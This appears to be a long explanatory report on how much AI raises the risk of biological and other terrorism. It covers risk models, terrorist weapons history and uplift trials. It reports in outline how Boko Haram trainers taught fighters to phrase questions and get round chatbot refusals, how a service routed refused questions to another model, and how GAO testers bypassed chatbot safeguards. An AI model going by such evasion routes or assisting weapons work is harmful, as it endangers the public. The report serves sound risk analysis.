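AI is most likely to help by finding and explaining scattered research, putting tasks in order and suggesting why an experiment failed. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (April 2025) reported that leading models did better than human scientists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

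AI may help much less with materials and hands-on skill than with advice. If an attack requires a step that depends on these and has only a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however good the advice on the other steps. AI could still help somewhat by coaching people as they practise.

AI could make it easier or harder for attackers to keep their plans secret. An attacker with an AI adviser may not need to recruit scientists, which would remove one of Mueller's barriers and leave fewer people who could go to the police. But asking a closed model for help gives the company that runs it a chance to notice.

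### From a chain to a risk estimate

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) uses a chain of this kind to estimate a yearly risk. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, covers only what he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". In this scenario, one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

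Righetti starts with the number of people who have the relevant education and enough money. He multiplies this by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also overcome obstacles such as screening and the police, and the share who would try in a given year. This gives the expected number of capable attackers per year. He then multiplies that number by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and by the number of deaths if it does.

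He compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two tests and nobody has added further safeguards. In the first test, a controlled trial, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus. In the second, it helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. The table gives his central inputs.

| Righetti's input | Laboratory biologists with a doctorate | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
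|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, without the AI advance | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, with it | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would also overcome the other obstacles, in both cases | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, without the AI advance | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
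| Would try in a given year, with it | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

In both cases an attack has about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people. Since every input is uncertain, Righetti ran simulations that drew each one from a range. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes, so in almost every year nobody would die this way, but in a rare year millions might.

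Righetti's 90% ranges for the yearly chance are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI advance and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis, so their estimates were not independent.

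Multiplying the central inputs produces the shift that Amodei fears, with most of the extra risk coming from people without doctorates in biology. Without the AI advance, biologists with doctorates make up about 70% of the expected attackers, although they are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the table. With the advance, they make up less than 20%, because the other groups are so much larger.

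However, Righetti's inputs don't support Amodei's negative correlation. In the table, a biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try in a given year as a science graduate, presumably because people tend to attempt what they know how to do. Perhaps for the same reason, the share of people in the other two groups who would try doubles once AI can help them. Without that doubling, the risk with AI would be about two-fifths lower.

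The share of people who would try is also one of the inputs with the least evidence. For science graduates, Righetti relied partly on a search of past cases, which found about two people in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, so a third case would have raised that figure by half.

Righetti has estimated how long people would persist, which is relevant to Amodei's point about patience. Of the people willing to spend one month on such a weapon, he estimates that only 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. An AI system that helped only the most persistent would therefore add few attackers. To add many, it would have to make the work quick enough for people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

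A small yearly risk adds up over time. According to a 2018 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, a 10% chance of nuclear terrorism each year amounts to near certainty over 50 years. Righetti's central yearly figures are much lower, but over 50 years they come to about 7% without the AI advance and 39% with it. These totals assume that nothing else changes in that time, including the defences.

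*A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, a reply to Mueller, argues that the consequences of an attack would be so terrible that whether its probability is 1% or 20% is relatively unimportant to the response. That may be true of cheap precautions, but expensive ones could easily be worth their cost at 20% and not at 1%.

No single estimate deserves much confidence. Published figures for the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism have ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) adds that analysts can't list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, let alone give each item a probability. Righetti's figure leaves out larger groups, states and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so he suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level.

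### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument in general terms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

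Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which people can make a nuclear bomb from just glass, metal and a battery. Some people would use one out of hatred or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 worldwide. In reality, a nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom regards as luck.

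Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. The epidemic in Righetti's central estimate would be far too small to meet this definition.

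The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilisation. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could release a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. A technology might also threaten civilisation without involving small groups, by giving governments a strong reason to strike first.

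Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people with the motive would help much. In the simple formula, halving that number halves the expected number of attackers. But if one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, cutting the number from 1,000 to 500 barely lowers the risk. Since nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, he guesses that halving the number of people with the motive might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. He therefore puts more weight on policing and global governance.

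The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to the paper in a post called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry claimed that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely extreme cases leads to bad policy, as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". The data he asked for would be a good test of whether the danger has been growing, but a weaker test of the hypothesis itself, which could be true of a technology that nobody has invented yet.

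That is also a weakness in the hypothesis. A long safe history can't refute it, and the hypothesis doesn't establish whether AI-assisted biology is a black ball or a grey one. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, objected that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing will eventually find the black ball. Bostrom does not claim that disaster is inevitable. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

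### Does defence lag behind attack?

In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when destruction becomes easy and may close when an affordable defence appears. He would like protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones, or at least soon afterwards. Whether defence lags therefore depends partly on how long a vulnerability stays open, which varies a great deal between technologies.

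Amodei expects a long gap between attack and defence in biology, because a disease can spread faster than defenders can organise vaccination. In 2020 researchers designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but no regulator approved one after full trials until December. Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders could keep up if they invested enough.

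In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) gives an example of defence catching up. If AI made large-scale fraud easy, the first incidents would push banks to spend more on detection, including AI-based detection, and much of the danger might pass before the losses became too great. He thinks AI may also help software developers find and fix flaws at least as much as it helps attackers exploit them, though he doesn't count on this in the short run.

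Defenders can learn from early incidents if those incidents are small, but the first one involving a contagious disease might be large. If an attack requires many steps, however, most attempts will fail, and police will learn of some of the failures. Righetti cites studies in which 21% to 26% of lone attackers told someone specific details of their plans, and another in which 76% gave something away. A wave of amateur attempts would therefore probably produce some warning, though failures in a private laboratory might go unnoticed.

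Some defences can be put in place before an attack. A vaccine usually has to match the disease, but masks and equipment that cleans the air work against many diseases, so governments can buy them in advance. Controls on materials can also be set up early, and Karnofsky accepts that strict enough controls might make a weapon impossible to produce even with expert advice. Suppliers of synthetic DNA already know how to screen orders, so the delay in making screening compulsory has been mostly political.

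## What have terrorists done with advanced technology?

Terrorists have killed far more people with guns, bombs and vehicles than with weapons of mass destruction. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a US news site on military affairs, terrorists have not yet carried out a nuclear or radiological attack, and bombings have often killed more people than the worst chemical attack. But a few groups tried hard to make chemical or biological weapons, and their attempts are the best evidence of how difficult making them was before AI.

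### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. It had tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists and engineers from leading universities. Police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion, so the cult built laboratories and bought chemicals for years with little interference.

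In the early 1990s the cult tried to spread a toxin and then live bacteria in and around Tokyo. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes this as the most extensive biological weapons programme ever uncovered outside a government. As far as anyone knows, the programme killed nobody. When the cult sprayed bacteria from one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell, but the bacteria were a harmless variety.

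The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill the judges in a lawsuit that involved the cult. Seven people died, and an eighth died of her injuries 14 years later. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) gives a toll of 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Some later counts give 14 deaths because they include a woman who died in 2020 after the gas had left her severely disabled.

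Thirteen deaths is a small number for a nerve gas attack on crowded trains. The cult's leaders expected a police raid and had the gas made in a hurry, so it was weak. With more time, they might have killed many more people.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the most detailed study of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons. His team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation, given when the study came out, of why the cult had done better with chemistry than with biology. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had a scientific education but lacked this tacit knowledge.

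Asahara's leadership of the cult also hampered its weapons work. He limited the work to a small circle of loyal followers, which protected the secret but left few people who could spot mistakes or dared to report them. He was also drawn to ambitious projects, and his followers moved between biological weapons, chemical weapons, rifles and other schemes before getting most of them to work.

Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult, which kept trying to make weapons for about five years. A group with fewer resources might have given up sooner. The cult's persistence is a reason for caution about estimates such as Righetti's, in which most would-be attackers lose interest within months, because those estimates concern individuals and very small groups. A cult can keep its members at work for much longer.

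Writers have drawn opposite lessons from Aum since the 1990s. According to the *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to early research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sceptics stressed the cult's difficulties, while others stressed that it had carried out a chemical attack at all. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that forecasts of a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years soon followed.

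### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

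If the FBI was right, the man who sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest known biological attack by a non-state actor, was far from a novice. He had decades of experience, a government laboratory and legal access to the bacteria. But the death toll is a poor measure of what such a person could do. Some of the letters named the disease or told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that he wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

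A less skilled group had already infected many more people, though without killing any. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food in an Oregon town to keep voters home during a local election.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda talked about weapons of mass destruction much more than it used them. At a meeting before September 11, Osama bin Laden told a sympathetic Pakistani nuclear scientist that al-Qaeda had material for a nuclear bomb, which was almost certainly false. In November 2001 he told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but none ever appeared.

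From late 2006 to mid-2007, Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine, which Iraqis used to treat drinking water, to a series of bombs. The group had grown out of the insurgency after the American invasion of 2003. Fear that Saddam Hussein would give chemical weapons to terrorists had helped to bring about that invasion. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, later said that the blasts were killing people, not the chlorine.

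The same group later became the Islamic State, which seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014. It attracted some 40,000 foreign recruits over time, and at its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine as a weapon dozens of times. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, which armies had used a century earlier, but only at low concentrations. The Islamic State had far more money, land and people than Aum, and much less need to hide, but it still didn't produce a chemical weapon that killed large numbers of people.

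Several people have tried to make the poison ricin. Police found such plots in Britain in 2003, in Cologne in 2018 and in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025, where one of the suspects was a doctor. None of the plotters managed to use the poison.

### Guns and vehicles

Attackers with much simpler weapons have often killed more people. In 2016 a man with no training from any terrorist group shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

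| Attack | Attackers | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995 | A cult with its own scientists | Nerve gas | 13 or 14 |
| US letters, 2001 | A biodefence scientist, according to the FBI | Anthrax | 5 |
| Orlando, 2016 | One man | Guns | 49 |
| Nice, 2016 | One man | Lorry | 86 |
| New York, 2017 | One man | Pickup truck | 8 |
| New Orleans, 2025 | One man | Pickup truck | 14 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how deadly conventional attacks are, because the shooting and most of the vehicle attacks in the table were unusually deadly, and many other such attacks kill nobody. But the Tokyo attack was also the deadliest of its kind, so an attacker who had read about all of these cases would have had little reason to choose a chemical weapon.

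Most attackers choose conventional weapons. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 study by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Why well-funded groups failed

Byman and Subrahmanian say terrorist groups are cautious because failure does them so much harm. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to the rest of the network. A terrorist group also can't safely test a weapon hundreds of times, as a company can with a product, because every test gives someone a chance to notice.

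Secrecy also makes it harder to build skill. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes as well as Aum, argued that the necessary knowledge belongs to teams rather than individuals, and that scientists acquire it by working side by side over many years. A secret programme has to divide its staff into small groups that don't talk to one another, so a solution one group finds may never reach the group that needs it, a problem that even governments with large budgets ran into.

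An AI system might partly replace the missing colleague, since it can discuss a failed experiment without any connection to the network, but it doesn't provide years of practice.

Byman and Subrahmanian see more danger from cults and people who hate society as a whole than from other terrorists, since even the Islamic State had supporters to protect. Aum, one such cult, made the most serious attempt at a biological weapon. The small number of attempts may therefore reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability.

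The public record is also incomplete. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says nobody knows how many biological plots failed, how many the authorities stopped and how many the plotters abandoned because the work was too hard. The Greek news site Enikos reported his remarks from a New York Times analysis. If there were many such plots, the barriers have been high, and AI might matter a great deal by lowering them. If there were very few, most terrorists never wanted such a weapon, and AI would matter a great deal only if it also made them want one.

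### How Boko Haram used AI

The most detailed evidence about a terrorist group's use of AI comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a July 2026 study of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the movement's main factions, one of which is loyal to the Islamic State. Juelich told a journalist that she could get the interviews only because she had worked on the group for almost a decade and built up trust, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

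The former members said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They had asked these systems to identify captured military equipment, explain why weapons weren't working and help improve bombs. They had also asked for tactical advice and help working out why an attack had failed. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with the help of AI that 20 were sometimes enough.

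Both factions had set up special AI units. Ordinary fighters usually could not use the systems, so they sent their questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked the AI and passed on the answers. Foreign operatives, some with links to the Islamic State, visited the camps with laptops and taught selected commanders how to phrase questions and get round refusals. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one training session. When a company blocked an account, the unit moved to another.

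Juelich reports in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group began using AI in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. A former commander explained AI's appeal to her by saying, "Trial and error can kill you." AI was a way to learn from mistakes without making them, which is especially valuable when working with explosives.

The interviews can't establish how much difference the AI made. HSToday notes that the study neither measures the improvement nor claims that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former fighters may also misremember, or exaggerate to please an interviewer. Even if the bombs became more powerful, the foreign trainers may have been responsible, since the people who taught the group to use AI could also have taught it about explosives. Members of two rival factions told similar stories,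 which makes it more likely that the group used AI in these ways but doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the trainers.

Other researchers had seen much less. An analysis by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found "little sophistication" in African terrorist groups' use of AI. Both accounts could be accurate, because researchers who look for terrorists online mostly find propaganda, and they can't see a commander's private questions to a chatbot about a broken weapon. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) conclude that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones to other armed groups so far. Juelich's account of visiting trainers suggests that knowledge of AI has begun to spread in the same way.

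The interviews contain no evidence of an AI-assisted weapon of mass destruction. Some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group had used AI only for conventional fighting.

### Other attackers and their chatbots

Individuals have used chatbots for conventional attacks too. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a plan and a manifesto with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, Indian investigators allege that a suspect in the Delhi bombing of November 2025 learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT.

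Known plots involving AI rose sharply in 2025, according to research summarised in *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Much of this rise would have happened even if AI gave attackers no advantage. Hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots around this time, so some terrorists were bound to use them too, as earlier terrorists had used search engines.

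Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its models, describes a more technically ambitious case, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. Juelich identifies the group as the Houthis, an armed movement that governs much of the area. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of its requests, but not all. The Houthis already had rockets and engineers, so this case is better evidence that AI can save a capable group time than that it can make an incapable group dangerous.

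In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and assembled largely viable attack plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office ran too few tests to compare the companies.

### The scientists in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. The company believed it was the first AI developer to publish such evidence. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

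Dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, got access to Claude through a service that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. The developers set up the service to send sensitive questions to another company's model when Claude was likely to refuse them. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards limited this researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these models had mostly given clerical help. In a third case, a user drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

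The other two cases involved toxins, and the work had largely medical aims. Anthropic's filters let most of it through, because the company had designed them to keep novices from obtaining known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A molecule that blocks nerve signals might become either a painkiller or a poison, and a request for help with either can look the same.

Anthropic says the cases are evidence that scientists with links to states of concern want to use its models for dual-use research and will go to some trouble to do so, but not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who read the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Enikos reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist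 at Stanford, thought the effect of chatbots like Claude on biological risk had been relatively limited so far.

We can learn little about terrorists from these cases, because all five involved people who already had the training and, in several cases, a state's support. Anthropic withheld so much that outsiders can't check its account, and it has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. It also chose its most notable cases, so novices may have tried without appearing among the five, though one who had made serious progress towards a weapon would presumably have been notable enough to include.

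### Adopters or pioneers?

Byman and Subrahmanian call terrorists "capable adopters" of technology who are seldom pioneers. The September 11 hijackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. The Islamic State spread its propaganda on commercial social media. In 2023, the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. On this view, AI will make lower-level attackers somewhat more competent, but the most dangerous weapons will remain too difficult and unreliable for most groups.

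Boko Haram fits this description well. It used commercial products for familiar kinds of violence and learned from people who had already used those products. But it also adopted AI quickly. If terrorists wait until a technology is cheap and reliable, their caution protects other people only until then, and AI developers are trying to make their products both. Open-weight models could shorten the wait further. The co-founder of Cinder, a company that sells safety services to AI developers, argues in War on the Rocks that violent groups will find such models very attractive, though he acknowledges his commercial interest.

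Some terrorism researchers now doubt that past failures are a good guide to the future. Aum and the Islamic State failed because the work was hard, and AI and synthetic biology may be making it easier. In August 2026 scientists announced that they had used AI to create viruses that had never existed in nature. Sixteen of them worked, though they infect only bacteria. Many of the better-educated terrorists also have technical training. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineering was by far the most common subject among violent extremists who had been to university. But training in engineering doesn't give someone the hands-on skill to grow bacteria, and it took expert scientists to make the new viruses.

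In the 31 years since the Tokyo attack, no small group has caused the kind of epidemic Righetti studied, one that kills more than 10,000 people. This is good evidence against the most alarming claims about the past risk, but it is consistent with Righetti's estimate. If the chance of such an epidemic had been 10% a year, there would have been only about a 4% chance of going 31 years without one. At 0.15% a year, his central estimate without the AI advance, that chance would have been about 95%.

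They would also give poor warning. If AI raised the yearly risk to 1%, his central estimate with the advance, there would still be about a 90% chance of no such epidemic in the next ten years. People who believed that nothing had changed would feel vindicated, although the risk had risen more than sixfold. A change of that size would show up much sooner in tests of what AI enables people to do in a laboratory.

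## Does AI help an unskilled person make a biological weapon?

AI models now answer difficult questions about laboratory work better than most virologists, and novices who use them score much higher on written biology problems than novices with only the internet. But in the one large laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the main tasks no more often than novices without it. That trial used models from mid-2025, which made mistakes that newer ones avoid. Nobody has yet shown that AI enables an unskilled person to make a dangerous virus, or ruled it out for the newest models.

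### Three ways to measure the help

The easiest evidence to gather comes from knowledge tests, in which researchers ask AI models and human experts the same questions. Researchers can repeat a test within days of a new model's release. A high score is good evidence that a model has information an attacker would need. But a novice might not know what to ask, might not notice a wrong answer, or might carry out good advice badly.

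In a computer-based trial, researchers give some people AI and others only the internet, then compare their written work. This measures uplift directly, but only for written tasks. If the task is to plan an attack, experts have to estimate whether the plan would work, since nobody can try it out.

Laboratory trials make the same comparison while people do physical work with harmless materials. They come closest to answering the question, but they cost a lot and take months, so there are very few, and the AI models tested are out of date by the time the results appear. They also leave out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining the materials, hiding from the police and spreading the disease.

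### The first trials

Two trials from early 2024 found that AI gave little or no help. RAND, a US research organisation, asked 15 small teams to plan a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the two groups' scores were close. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that models of that generation did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

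OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed tasks covering the main stages of making a biological weapon, and graders scored the accuracy of their answers out of ten. Average scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

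Both trials were too small to detect a modest effect. RAND's teams also had to use public chatbots, which sometimes refused to answer. OpenAI gave its biologists a special version that did not refuse, which may be one reason they gained more than the students.

### Better scores on knowledge tests

In April 2025 SecureBio, a US non-profit, and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test. It covers practical problems in experiments with viruses and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. About three dozen leading experts took parts of the test and scored 22% on average, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. More recent models have scored between 55% and 61%.

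The experts' score of 22% understates their ability. Each question presents a list of statements, and a person scores only by picking every true one and no false ones. Someone who understands the problem but misjudges one statement gets nothing. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, as they would in a laboratory. The models were marked the same way, so they did outperform the experts, but at answering questions that experts had already put into precise technical language.

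In some newer tests, models carry out tasks. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents, which can use software to complete a task on their own, matched or beat experts at jobs that combine biology and programming. One OpenAI model also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. A robot like this could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, but somebody would still have to get access to one and supply the right materials.

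### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much of this knowledge reaches novices. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several AI models got just over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

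The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. The share of right answers was about 3.4 times as high with AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, objects that 17% is still a low score. That is true, but the problems were very hard. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI scored 28%, higher than the experts' average.

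The models usually scored higher alone than novices did using them, which implies that many participants either asked poor questions or overruled good answers. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search, which would mean that AI had helped mainly by finding information. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result only weakly supports that idea.

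AI has helped less with planning a whole attack. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts, 139 of whom played a lone attacker planning a biological attack with $7,500. These 139 had taken at least one college-level biology course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

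Amazon's model did not materially improve plans for biological attacks. Experts estimated the chance that the AI-assisted plans would cause the intended casualties, at least 100, and their lowest average estimate was 2.6%. But the researchers set a demanding standard, counting an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. A smaller benefit could have gone unreported, and the result applies only to Amazon's model. Only the improvement in plans for radiological attacks met the standard, and Amazon retrained the model and tested it again before release.

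### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A randomly chosen group of 77 had the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the models' usual filters on dangerous answers removed. The other 76 had only the internet.

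The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, their tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of materials and a description of each goal, but no teacher and no written procedure.

The main result was the number of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

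The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. That also left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

Even so, it is evidence against a very large effect. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95% range for the effect of AI, from about ten fewer successes per 100 people to about seven more. In Righetti's risk estimate, the dangerous case was a model that enabled ten more of every 100 science graduates to make a virus. The models of mid-2025 probably fell short of that, at least for novices with eight weeks to learn.

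There were also signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

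### Poor skill or bad advice?

The novices' failure in the trial has two main explanations. They may have lacked hands-on skill, in which case better chatbots may not help them much, or the chatbots may have given them bad advice, in which case better ones could help a great deal.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that biology takes skill, like plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing many times under supervision. Even moving a small amount of liquid correctly can take a student more than 50 attempts. The trial provides some support for her view, because both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model.

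But more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to acquire than specialists assume.

In a RAND paper from December 2025, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety tests exaggerate the need for tacit knowledge, because people can put most of the important steps into words. One of their examples is the Norwegian terrorist who taught himself to make a large bomb before his attacks in 2011. They also asked three models from 2024 about the stages of recovering a dangerous virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

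Nobody followed that guidance in a laboratory, so the paper is better evidence about the quality of the advice than about a novice's chance of success. The Norwegian case also concerns chemistry rather than biology, which Aum Shinrikyo found much harder.

Bad advice explains part of the result. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models to see what had gone wrong in the DNA task.

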